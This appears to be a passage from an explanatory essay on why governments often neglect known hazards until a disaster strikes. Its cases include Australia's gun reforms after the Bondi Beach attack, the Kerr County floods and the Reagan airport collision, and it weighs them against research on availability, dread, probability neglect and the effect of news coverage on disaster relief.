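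New Zealand's Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons less than four weeks after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. Only one member voted against the ban.

Conservative governments tightened gun laws in Britain and Australia, so whether a government is on the left or right does not always predict whether it will tighten or loosen them after a shooting. The main parties in these countries broadly agreed on the direction of change. These three famous cases have no comparison group, so they cannot show how often a single shooting leads to national reform.

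Britain and New Zealand also neglected known risks. Britain banned most semi-automatic rifles in 1988, after a massacre in Hungerford, but left handguns largely alone until Dunblane. In New Zealand, an official review in 1997 recommended much tighter controls, including a register of all guns, but governments did not act on most of the recommendations until Christchurch.

### Australia after Bondi Beach

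On December 14, 2025, a father and son opened fire on a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. The father, Sajid Akram, had legally bought six guns even though his son had come to the attention of counter-terrorism authorities, according to The Queenslander's *‘Something has failed’* (2026).

In the same week, Australia's federal government promised the largest national gun buyback since 1996. It also asked the states and territories to agree on stricter laws by March 2026 and pass them by July 1, according to the Prime Minister's announcement, *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*.

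Within days, New South Wales, which includes Sydney, limited most owners to four guns and cut the length of a licence from five years to two. Farmers and sporting shooters may have up to ten (The Queenslander, *Buyback bookings*, 2026). The federal parliament passed its own laws in January, including one to set up the buyback.

The rest of the country moved much more slowly. In January the police ministers had not yet endorsed final proposals, and the Northern Territory objected to some of them, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Joint Police Ministers Council and SCAG communique January 2026* (2026). All the leaders signed an updated National Firearms Agreement on August 26, more than eight months after the attack. Bernama's *Australian Leaders Sign Agreement To Strengthen Gun Laws* reports that the agreement limits gun licences to Australian citizens and bans the manufacture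 of 3D-printed guns.

States and territories could sign the agreement without committing to the buyback, and by November only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined it. The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026) lists Queensland, Victoria, South Australia and the Northern Territory as having declined, while Western Australia had run its own buyback in 2024. The two that joined have about 29 percent of the country's 4.1 million guns, according to figures in the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026).

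Tasmania, where the Port Arthur massacre took place, chose a separate scheme. Its lower house passed a bill by 16 votes to 15, according to The Point's *Tasmania’s new firearm legislation falls short of National Cabinet agreement*. Augustine (2026) reports in *Gun reforms pass, but caps excluded* that the bill sets no limit on how many guns a person can own.

Money may be one reason the response was weaker than in 1996. The federal government paid for the guns it bought after Port Arthur, but this time it asked the states to pay half, and Queensland's premier gave the cost as a reason for refusing. Party politics explains only some of the refusals, since Labor governed Victoria and South Australia as well as New South Wales when the federal government announced the scheme. Australia also already had strict gun laws in 2025, so there was less to change.

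The government pointed out that Australia now has more guns than at the time of the Port Arthur shooting. But the population has grown by about half since then, so the higher total doesn't necessarily mean that there are more guns per person or that the risk has risen.

Some of the new measures respond directly to what went wrong. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet*, the updated agreement allows federal agencies to share criminal intelligence with the states. This might help police spot a licence holder whose son is a suspected extremist. The limit of four guns is less closely connected to the attack, because four guns would still have been enough to arm both men. But it affects many other people, since Australia has about 4.4 guns for every licence.

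New South Wales also acted before anyone had fully investigated the attack. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, later recommended both a new firearms agreement and the buyback in its interim report, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*. In September, SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026) reported that the commission's final report had been delayed.

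The buyback in New South Wales opened on November 2. The state estimates that owners may have to give up as many as 274,000 guns, or 24 percent of those on its register. Before then, owners had made appointments to hand in 2,430 guns, less than 1 percent of that estimate, but they are due to have a year to take part.

Opponents have already tried to undo the reforms. A motion to scrap the buyback failed in September (Crosby, 2026, *Gun debate gagged, motion to disallow buyback fails*). In November, a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales heard evidence on a bill to repeal the new restrictions. Leon Elski, who had shielded his eight-year-old daughter with his body at Bondi, supported the laws but was willing to discuss changes to the details. Graham Park, president of the Shooters Union, wanted the laws repealed and complained that the government had taken only days to choose "an easy target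 and an easy answer".

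## Known hazards left alone between disasters

After most disasters, people discover that someone had warned of the danger. The warning may mean very little, because large organisations record thousands of worries and people look afterward for the one that came true.

A stricter test counts a hazard as known only if, before the disaster, officials had documented it and had a remedy available with an estimated cost. This excludes vague warnings and allows the remedy's cost to be compared with the danger. Officials may still have been right to leave such a hazard alone, since some remedies cost more than they are worth.

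### Kerr County's flood warnings

Kerr County lies on the upper Guadalupe River in the Texas Hill Country, where heavy rain can make a shallow river deadly within an hour or two. In 1987 a flood on the Guadalupe killed ten teenagers who were leaving a summer camp.

In 2015, a flood on the Blanco River, near Kerr County, killed 13 people and destroyed nearly 400 homes. The flood led the commissioners who govern the county to begin discussing how to upgrade its 1980s warning system, according to Click2Houston's *Years of plans, yet Kerr County did not move forward* (2025). By October 2016 they had an engineering study, which recommended adding dozens of monitors to the 20 already at low river crossings. Good Morning America counted ten more meetings on the subject in 2016 after one in March.

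The county then applied for a federal grant of $731,413 toward $976,000 of gauges, water detectors and other equipment, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The county would have paid the remaining $245,000 or so. Officials had therefore documented the hazard and estimated the cost of a remedy eight years before the flood of July 2025.

Several groups of people turned the system down or declined to pay for it:

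- **Residents and local officials.** Some objected to the cost and noise of sirens. One commissioner worried about sirens going off in the middle of the night, according to Michigan Public (2025). The commissioners dropped the sirens and kept the sensors.
- **The city of Kerrville.** The county's largest city declined to join a grant application that would have cost it $50,000, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.
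- **The state's emergency agency.** It distributes the federal money in Texas, and it passed over the county twice. The first time it found a fault in the application, and the second time it favoured places that Hurricane Harvey had hit in 2017.
- **The local river authority.** A state flood fund later offered it a $50,000 grant and an interest-free loan for the other $950,000. Local officials doubted that they could repay the loan and feared state penalties if they failed, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

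The federal programme pays for prevention only in states that have recently had a declared disaster, so Texas had funds to distribute partly because of Hurricane Harvey. Kerr County wanted some of that money but did not get it because the state, understandably, spent it where the hurricane had struck. A county that asks for help before its own disaster will tend to lose to one that has just had a disaster, even if both face the same danger.

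The loan would have cost about $32,000 a year for thirty years, in a county of about 53,000 people. If a flood as deadly as the one in 1987 comes once every 40 years and the equipment lasts for 20, the expected number of deaths over those 20 years is five. American regulators typically accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the system would have had to prevent between 2 and 20 percent of those deaths to be worth its price, depending on the figure used. This estimate leaves out upkeep, but it uses only what officials could have known in 2017.

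The Guadalupe flooded before dawn on July 4, 2025. The floods that weekend killed more than 130 people in Central Texas, including at least 107 in Hill Country communities, according to The Texas Tribune's *Plans for flood warning system floundered before Hill Country floods* (2025). Tom Moser, who had pushed for the flood warning system as a commissioner, told Michigan Public (2025) that sirens would have saved lives. He may well be right, but the county had already removed the sirens from its plan. The sensors alone would have helped only if someone had been awake to read them and able to reach people in their cabins.

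### What Texas did afterward

Within about two months of the flood, Texas passed laws requiring sirens in flood-prone areas and barring camps from housing children in floodplains. Kerr County had its sirens by the first anniversary but had not finished a plan for using them, according to Grunau and Satija's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Texas Standard, 2026). Local officials would not tell reporters what rainfall or river level would set off the sirens, or what people should do when they heard one. The office responsible for the plan listed one employee on its website, the article reported.

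Floods returned to the Hill Country that same month and tested the new warning systems (ABC News, *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems*, 2026). Lawmakers thought some of their changes were already helping, but many of the state's biggest flood-control projects were still years from completion (Gainey, *As flooding returns to Hill Country, Texas lawmakers say new safety laws*, 2026). A county can buy a siren within a year, while public attention is still high, but large flood works will need money and political support long after that.

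The Texas case fits the argument's four premises fairly well. The chance of a flood was about the same in 2017 as in 2025, and new information does not easily explain why the county bought sirens only after the disaster. Officials did learn that a flood could kill ten times as many people as the one in 1987, but the system had looked worth buying even before they knew that.

### Close calls near Reagan airport

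On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Washington's Reagan National Airport to land. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died, in the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates such accidents.

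The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the river that passed under the approach to the airport's runway 33. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, directly over the east bank, would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and the gap would have been smaller farther out over the water. Many Army pilots believed that staying below 200 feet kept them safely apart from the jets, but the FAA, which runs air traffic control, had never designed the route to do that.

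Controllers at the airport had seen the danger. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, describes two attempts to deal with it:

1. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided. A group of controllers proposed moving the route east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security".
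2. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots, one of them where the collision later happened. The FAA's charting office left them off because it used hotspots only for aircraft on the ground.

The FAA's rules required a yearly review of each helicopter chart, but the agency could not show investigators that it had ever done this review for the Washington chart.

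Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter near Reagan National Airport came within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. Many of these encounters were probably routine, with the pilots keeping apart by sight. In 85 of them, however, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

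### Was the collision risk a known hazard?

The collision risk passes the test less clearly than the flood risk in Texas, because the NTSB found no written record of the request to move the route, any reply, or an estimate of what the move would cost. The account of the request depends on what members of the group remembered after the collision, which killed 67 people.

One common measure also made the airport look fairly safe. Airliners carry equipment that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. In the five years before the collision, pilots near Reagan airport received 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so an official using this ranking to set priorities would have looked at more than a hundred other airports first.

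But the equipment does not issue these orders to a descending plane below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms. The measure therefore missed the last part of the approach, where planes crossed Route 4. The FAA had other data that covered low altitudes, and its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport over three years. Staff who reviewed these encounters mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none as a near collision. The airline, its pilots' union and the controllers' union all told investigators that they had not found a heightened risk in their own data.

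A few controllers knew about the hazard, but the FAA as an organisation did not recognise it. The failure in Texas was different because everyone involved had discussed the danger and the difficulty was paying for a remedy.

Officials had also argued for years about a second remedy, a receiver known as ADS-B In that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB urged the FAA to require it in 2008. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to start writing such a rule for busy airspace, but it repealed the instruction in 2018, before the FAA had issued anything. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA again declined to require the equipment for air tours, saying its existing rules were adequate. In the NTSB's simulation of the accident, such a system would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds for the warning they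 received.

### What changed after the collision

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision. If security had made the route indispensable, the agency could hardly have acted so fast. Perhaps the route could always have been moved, but nobody wanted to cause the inconvenience without an accident to justify it. An FAA official also told the NTSB's hearing that the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In, although the collision had changed little about what the technology could do.

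Congress took much longer. In February 2026 the ROTOR Act, a Senate bill requiring the receivers, fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House, 264 to 133 (DLA Piper, 2026). In April the House passed its own bill by 396 to 10 (AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). Almost everyone in Congress wanted a law, but the two chambers spent months disagreeing about which one to pass.

Senator Ted Cruz announced a deal in November alongside families of the victims (CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*). Four congressional committees settled the final text on December 7, 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The bill covers civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, except on high-security missions, and Congress had not yet voted on it when the committees announced the agreement (Newsday's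 *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026)). Aircraft would need the equipment by 2031 (Blair's *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash* (2026)), about six years after the collision and 23 years after the NTSB first urged the FAA to require it.

### Epidemics: panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe the funding of epidemic preparedness as a cycle of panic and neglect. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money. Roughly $600 million of this went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend over five years helping other countries detect and contain outbreaks. By early 2018 that money was running out, and the agency planned to cut the work from 49 countries to 10.

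The next epidemic, Zika, began before the government had spent all the Ebola money. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight the virus, which causes birth defects. Congress did not approve money until September, when it provided $1.1 billion. In the meantime, the administration took about $510 million from the Ebola funds to use against Zika.

Funding for routine preparedness had been shrinking for longer. The main federal programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies received about $515 million a year in the early 2000s, after September 11 and the anthrax letters. By 2020 it received about $275 million, and the fall is larger after adjusting for inflation.

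COVID-19 led to far more spending on relief than on preparedness. In 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, less than 5 percent of the cost of the March 2020 relief package alone. Congress did not provide it. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness required an extra $10.5 billion a year from donors. A new Pandemic Fund opened in 2022, and donors initially gave it about $2 billion in total.

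Forgetting explains only some of this neglect. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO. The officials responsible remembered COVID-19 and cut preparedness because they objected to the vaccines and to how the WHO had handled the pandemic. Other countries kept working on preparedness, and in May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement.

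### How a prevention programme survived its cancellation

A government could avoid Kerr County's difficulty by paying for prevention every year, whether or not a disaster has struck recently. FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, launched a programme for this during President Trump's first term, called Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC). It helps pay for projects such as levees, pump stations and tornado shelters.

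In April 2025 FEMA cancelled BRIC and halted about $3.6 billion of projects, according to NOTUS. The agency called the programme wasteful. Twenty states sued, citing a study that found savings of about $6 for each dollar spent, and a federal judge sided with them:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The judge temporarily barred FEMA from using BRIC's money for other purposes |
| December 11, 2025 | The judge ruled the cancellation unlawful and told FEMA to reverse it |
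| March 6, 2026 | FEMA had not complied, so the judge gave it 21 days to invite new applications |
| March 25, 2026 | FEMA offered up to $1 billion for new projects |

The judge objected that FEMA was moving BRIC's money into disaster relief and refusing to spend the yearly minimum Congress had required for prevention, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA’s Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*. The March order also required FEMA to tell the states the status of their existing projects (Michigan Attorney General, 2026).

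The Texas flood killed over 130 people three months after the cancellation and drew national attention to flood prevention, but it did not bring the programme back. FEMA reopened BRIC because of the court order (Bloomberg Government's *FEMA to Offer $1 Billion for Disaster Resilience After Lawsuit* (2026)). That order enforced a legal requirement that Congress had written years earlier.

The court order did not settle the future of other prevention money. When BRIC reopened, PBS News reported that President Trump had not approved any state's or tribe's request for hazard mitigation funding in a year. That year included the Texas flood. Kerr County had applied for this kind of funding, which usually accompanies a major disaster declaration.

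### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

Most of the cases so far are American, and in most of them a disaster led to at least some change. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 85 countries and did not find it.

Nohrstedt and colleagues used reports that governments had made under the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan for reducing disaster losses. Each government scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning, public education and preparedness. The researchers averaged each country's scores for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015, and measured policy change as the difference between the two averages.

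They then compared this change with each country's disasters in 2007–2011, measured by the number of events, deaths and people affected, and by economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's own long-term average, because a storm that would be extraordinary in one country may be ordinary in another. A score of 2 for deaths, for instance, means that disasters killed people at twice the country's usual rate.

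The correlation between unusually bad years and a country's improvement was very weak and slightly negative, whereas it should have been positive if disasters prompt reform. It stayed that way when the researchers changed the length of the long-term average and accounted for national income, the type of hazard and each country's starting score. There were a few exceptions. For example, countries with unusually large economic losses sometimes reported more progress on preparedness, though this depended on which years the researchers used for comparison.

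Individual countries differed a great deal. Chile's economic losses were more than five times the usual level, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase. Japan's losses were more than three times the usual level, mainly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but its score did not change. The largest increase, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

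The study weakens the premise that policy responses follow disasters, but its measure of policy is crude. Japan, for example, scored zero despite its nuclear reforms after Fukushima. Governments also graded themselves. The scores cover national policy, so they would largely leave out a county's sirens or a family's decision to buy flood insurance.

The study's timing could also hide reforms. If a country had a disaster in 2008 and reformed quickly, the reform would raise its baseline score, which covers 2007–2011. Its later improvement would then look smaller, and a fast response could look like none. A response as slow as the American earthquake programme of 1977, which Congress created partly because of an earthquake in 1964, would not show up either. I therefore think the result is good evidence that bad years do not reliably lead to broad national improvement within a few years, but much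 weaker evidence about whether a single famous disaster leads to particular laws.

### What happens when researchers study only reforms

Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that most earlier research consists of case studies of one or a few disasters. Researchers tend to choose disasters with interesting results, such as an earthquake that led to a new building code, over those that changed nothing. Social scientists call this selecting cases by their outcome.

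A made-up example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose we follow 200 similar regions for two years, and half of them have a disaster:

| | Major reform | No major reform |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 20 | 80 |
| No disaster | 15 | 85 |

A researcher who studies only the 20 regions that had both a disaster and a reform will find that a disaster came before every reform. Witnesses will probably say that the disaster caused the reform, and some will be right. But four out of five disasters led to no reform, and 15 percent of the regions without a disaster passed a reform. The disaster raised the chance of reform by only five percentage points, from 15 to 20 percent. To calculate this, the researcher also needs to count the regions that had a disaster but no reform, a reform but no disaster, and neither.

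The second row is the comparison group, which is needed because policy often improves even without an unusual disaster. About three-quarters of the countries in the 85-country study reported progress, including many that had no unusual disasters.

Several well-known examples were selected at least partly because governments acted. Birkland's list of laws that followed earthquakes leaves out earthquakes that weren't followed by a law, and the *Exxon Valdez* became a standard case partly because Congress acted. These cases can still show how a disaster changes policy, but not how often that happens.

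Stories of neglect, including the two in this section, have a similar weakness because they tend to come from places where a disaster happened. Reporters read through Kerr County's meeting records because more than a hundred people had died there. Other counties may have rejected sirens and then had no serious flood, and some of them may have been right to save the money. Investigators examined Reagan airport far more closely than the airports that had more collision warnings and no collision.

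A researcher measuring how often governments neglect known hazards would have to start with proposals and track what happened to each, whether or not a disaster followed. The applications to Texas's flood fund would be a reasonable place to start. The city of Robinson, for example, asked for about $2.4 million to buy and demolish homes in the path of floodwater. The Texas Tribune reported that the state offered $236,000 and required an engineering study that would have used up more than half of it.

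## Memory, fear and news coverage as an explanation

Kerr County discussed flood sirens for years but bought them only after the flood of July 2025. A common psychological explanation for this kind of delay is that people think a danger is more likely when they can easily recall examples of it. A vivid disaster is easy to remember, so people become alarmed, and officials act in response. If this is right, a disaster can lead to a new policy even though the underlying risk has not changed.

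Psychologists have good evidence on how memory and fear affect people's judgements of risk. It is less clear how these judgements affect policy. Officials may be as alarmed as everyone else, or they may be calm but answer to people who are alarmed.

### Availability

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested it with recordings of 39 names. Some named 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others named 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women.

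People heard a list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of the 99 who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group tried to write down the names, and on average remembered 12.3 of the famous ones but only 8.4 of the others. People apparently thought there were more famous names because those names were easier to remember.

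Judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency, such as fame or news coverage, makes an event memorable. In a 1978 study, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged how often various causes of death occur. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many, according to Read the Sequences' *Availability*. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common.

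People's insurance purchases follow a similar pattern. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites research showing that many more people have earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and that the share then declines steadily as memories fade. People on flood plains are also much less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood. Because these people are spending their own money, their purchases are stronger evidence of concern than answers to a poll. The rise in insurance after a disaster is not necessarily a mistake, since some buyers may have learned something from it.

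### Dread

Some dangers frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied this by asking students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and risk experts to rate thirty activities and technologies, from nuclear power to swimming. They rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it could kill many people at once.

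Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable characteristic. In a 1987 summary of this research, Slovic grouped several related characteristics as "dread". People see a dreaded risk as frightening, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and often fatal. The more they dread a risk, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

The four groups gave similar ratings on these characteristics but disagreed about how risky nuclear power was overall. The students and the League members ranked it the riskiest of the thirty, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths per year much more closely.

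Dread helps explain why nuclear accidents and terrorism lead to stronger reactions than floods do. It doesn't explain the timing very well, because an accident has to bring the dread to mind. People presumably dreaded nuclear power in the year before Fukushima too.

Dread is also not obviously an error, because a person can know the death tolls and still think the government should do more about a risk people cannot avoid than about one they choose. Sunstein accepts that the government should consider factors such as whether a risk falls mainly on poor people. But he doubts that different values explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public, and thinks much of it comes from people ignoring how likely a harm is.

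### Probability neglect

When people feel strong emotions about a possible harm, they focus on how bad it would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein calls this probability neglect.

Probability neglect is easy to confuse with availability. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood in the river town is 1 in 50. If a resident comes to believe after a flood that the chance is 1 in 5, that is availability, because an easily remembered flood has raised the resident's estimate. Another resident shows probability neglect by accepting that the chance is 1 in 50 but being willing to pay just as much for a levee if it were 1 in 500.

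Sunstein's clearest example is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid some chance of losing $20, or some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7.

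Sunstein also asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the cancer while others read a plain one. With the plain description, the larger risk raised the average offer by 173 percent, from about $71 to $194, but with the gruesome description the increase was only 81 percent, from about $133 to $241.

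The gap between those two increases was not statistically significant, so the arsenic experiment is only weak evidence that emotion makes people ignore probability. It does show that people give little weight to differences between small probabilities in general, since a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled what the students would pay. In another study that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Many people may not know how to use such numbers.

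All these answers were also hypothetical. People may think harder about probability when they can see what they would give up for a precaution. Frequent flyers, for instance, are less willing than others to accept delays and costs for a small reduction in the risk of an air disaster.

Sunstein cites further research in which people treat a risk below some threshold as zero and will pay little or nothing to insure against it. Above the threshold, they will pay much more than the expected loss. A disaster could therefore move a person from doing too little to doing too much, even if their estimate of the risk rose only slightly.

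### Why people neglect disasters they have not experienced

Availability also predicts neglect, because people who have never seen a disaster have no example to remember. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) examined how people treat rare events that they have to learn about from experience.

They gave 100 Israeli students a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the exact odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid. When they felt ready, they chose one of the buttons to play for real money. Three of the six problems were:

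| Share who chose | Students who read the odds | Students who pressed buttons |
|---|---|---|
| A certain loss of 3 points over a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32 over a certain gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| A 2.5% chance of winning 32 over a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The problem in the first row is like deciding whether to build a levee, because accepting a small, certain loss avoids a rare and much larger one. Most students who read the odds took the small loss, but most who learned from experience took the gamble.

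The main reason was that the students had not pressed the buttons many times. The median was 15 presses per problem, divided about equally between the two buttons, and 78 percent of the time students saw the rare result less often than expected from its true odds. In the problem with a 10 percent chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw the win.

The same thing would happen to towns. Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 1-in-50 chance of a flood every year, and people in each town remember the last 30 years:

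| Floods in 30 years | Number of towns | Yearly chance that experience suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 545 | Zero |
| One | 334 | 1 in 30 |
| Two or more | 121 | 1 in 15 or higher |

More than half the towns would underestimate the risk and the rest would overestimate it, even though nobody has misremembered anything and the average estimate across all the towns is correct. A town would switch from underestimating the risk to overestimating it on the day of its first flood. This could produce both neglect before a disaster and overreaction after it.

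Researchers disagree about how much of this result is psychological. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that the students had merely drawn unlucky samples and had chosen sensibly given what they saw. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) recounts this view but argues that people give rare events too little weight even apart from the effect of unlucky samples.

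One later experiment supports this explanation. People chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and the experimenters told them the odds. At first they tended to take the certain loss. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they tended to prefer the gamble, although they still knew the odds.

The dispute matters for policy. If people neglect floods only because they have seen too few of them, showing them a long river record should correct the mistake. But if people give more weight to a run of quiet years than to odds they already know, publishing the record will not be enough.

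Experience can also mislead people about how bad a disaster can be. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains seemed to be "very much prisoners of their experience". They tended to worry only about losses up to those of the largest flood they had recently seen. In Kerr County, people remembered the flood of 1987, which was far less deadly than the one in 2025.

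However, the county's commissioners had not forgotten about floods, and they dropped the sirens partly because residents objected to the price. The price may have seemed too high because people could not imagine a larger flood, but there is no direct evidence for this.

### Availability cascades

The explanation so far concerns individuals, and we might expect different people to make different mistakes. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) try to explain how a whole society can come to share the same mistake.

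Suppose a resident of the river town says a dam upstream is about to fail. A neighbour who knows nothing about dams believes it, and so does a third person who hears it from both of them. An engineer doubts the story but says nothing, because she worries people will think she doesn't care about their children. Each repetition makes the claim more believable, and nobody hears the objections.

Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade. It combines two kinds of influence:

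- **Informational cascade.** People who lack reliable information adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. This can be quite reasonable for each person, even if the belief is false.
- **Reputational cascade.** People say they share a belief, or keep quiet about their doubts, to gain approval or avoid criticism.

A striking event usually starts the cascade. Activists, companies, journalists or officials may then try to keep it going because it helps their cause. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs" and point out that their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both.

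A belief that spreads through a cascade may still be true. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns that trigger cascades often do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems, and cite the struggle for black civil rights as one example. To show that a cascade led to a disproportionate response, researchers still have to measure the risk.

### Was Love Canal an overreaction?

Kuran and Sunstein's first example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump that began leaking in the late 1970s. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) retells their account, in which officials measured the chemicals and found the leaks too small to harm health. Residents campaigned for help anyway, the story became national news, and the government relocated hundreds of families. In 1980 Congress passed the "Superfund"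 law to clean up toxic waste.

The case is weaker than it appears because it is very hard to show that a small neighbourhood is safe. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 births, and 3 percent of babies normally have a birth defect. If the chemicals doubled the rate, about six babies would be affected instead of three. But chance alone would produce six or more about one time in twelve, so a study could easily miss the doubling.

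Decades later, New York's health department studied former residents and found no overall increase in cancer, but more of the children born at Love Canal were premature than expected. The residents' worst fears seem to have been wrong, though the dump may have done some harm.

Superfund also covers waste sites all over the country, some of which may be more dangerous than Love Canal. We therefore can't judge whether the law is worth its cost just by knowing whether the alarm that led to it was exaggerated.

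It is also difficult to show that people at Love Canal were following one another, because neighbours who all smell chemicals in their basements may reach the same conclusion independently. To show a reputational cascade, a researcher would have to find people who privately doubted the danger but said otherwise in public, and such people have little reason to admit it.

Another of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, the explosion of TWA Flight 800, seems stronger, because the bomb that many people blamed never existed.

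### How much news coverage changes disaster relief

The worst disasters tend to get both the most coverage and the most help, so Eisensee and Strömberg used competing news, such as the Olympics, to isolate the effect of coverage on American relief.

Eisensee and Strömberg give the example of two storms in India. One killed 250 people in 1998, when there was little other news. The American networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster and released aid. The other killed a reported 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, and its victims got no American aid.

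Disasters can differ in many ways besides news coverage, so Eisensee and Strömberg measured how busy the news was after each disaster in their data. Their measure was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the following 40 days. Each extra minute lowered a disaster's chance of being covered by about 1.6 percentage points and its chance of receiving relief by about 1.2 points.

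These two figures give an estimate of the effect of coverage on relief. Of every 1,000 disasters, an extra minute of competing news pushes about 16 off the air, and about 12 lose relief. If the other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, then roughly three-quarters of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief because of it:

1.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.75

This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks cover if little else is happening. Using the Olympics as well, Eisensee and Strömberg put the effect of coverage for such disasters at about 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Coverage makes no difference when a catastrophe would get help anyway, or when a minor landslide would get none either way. Across all disasters, they think the average effect is probably no more than 16 points.

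About 19 percent of disasters received relief, and a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to receive it. It would have needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day.

Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether big stories affect relief by distracting officials directly rather than through news coverage. An ambassador might be less likely to think about a flood during a war, for example. They left out the most politically charged Olympics, and the effect on relief did not shrink. They also dropped the busiest third of each year's news and got a similar but less precise estimate for the effect of coverage. Any direct distraction would have to come from sport, which seems unlikely.

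The news also favours some disasters over others:

- **Type of disaster.** The networks covered about 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but less than 5 percent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. A food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.
- **Place.** A disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many people as a similar one in Europe.

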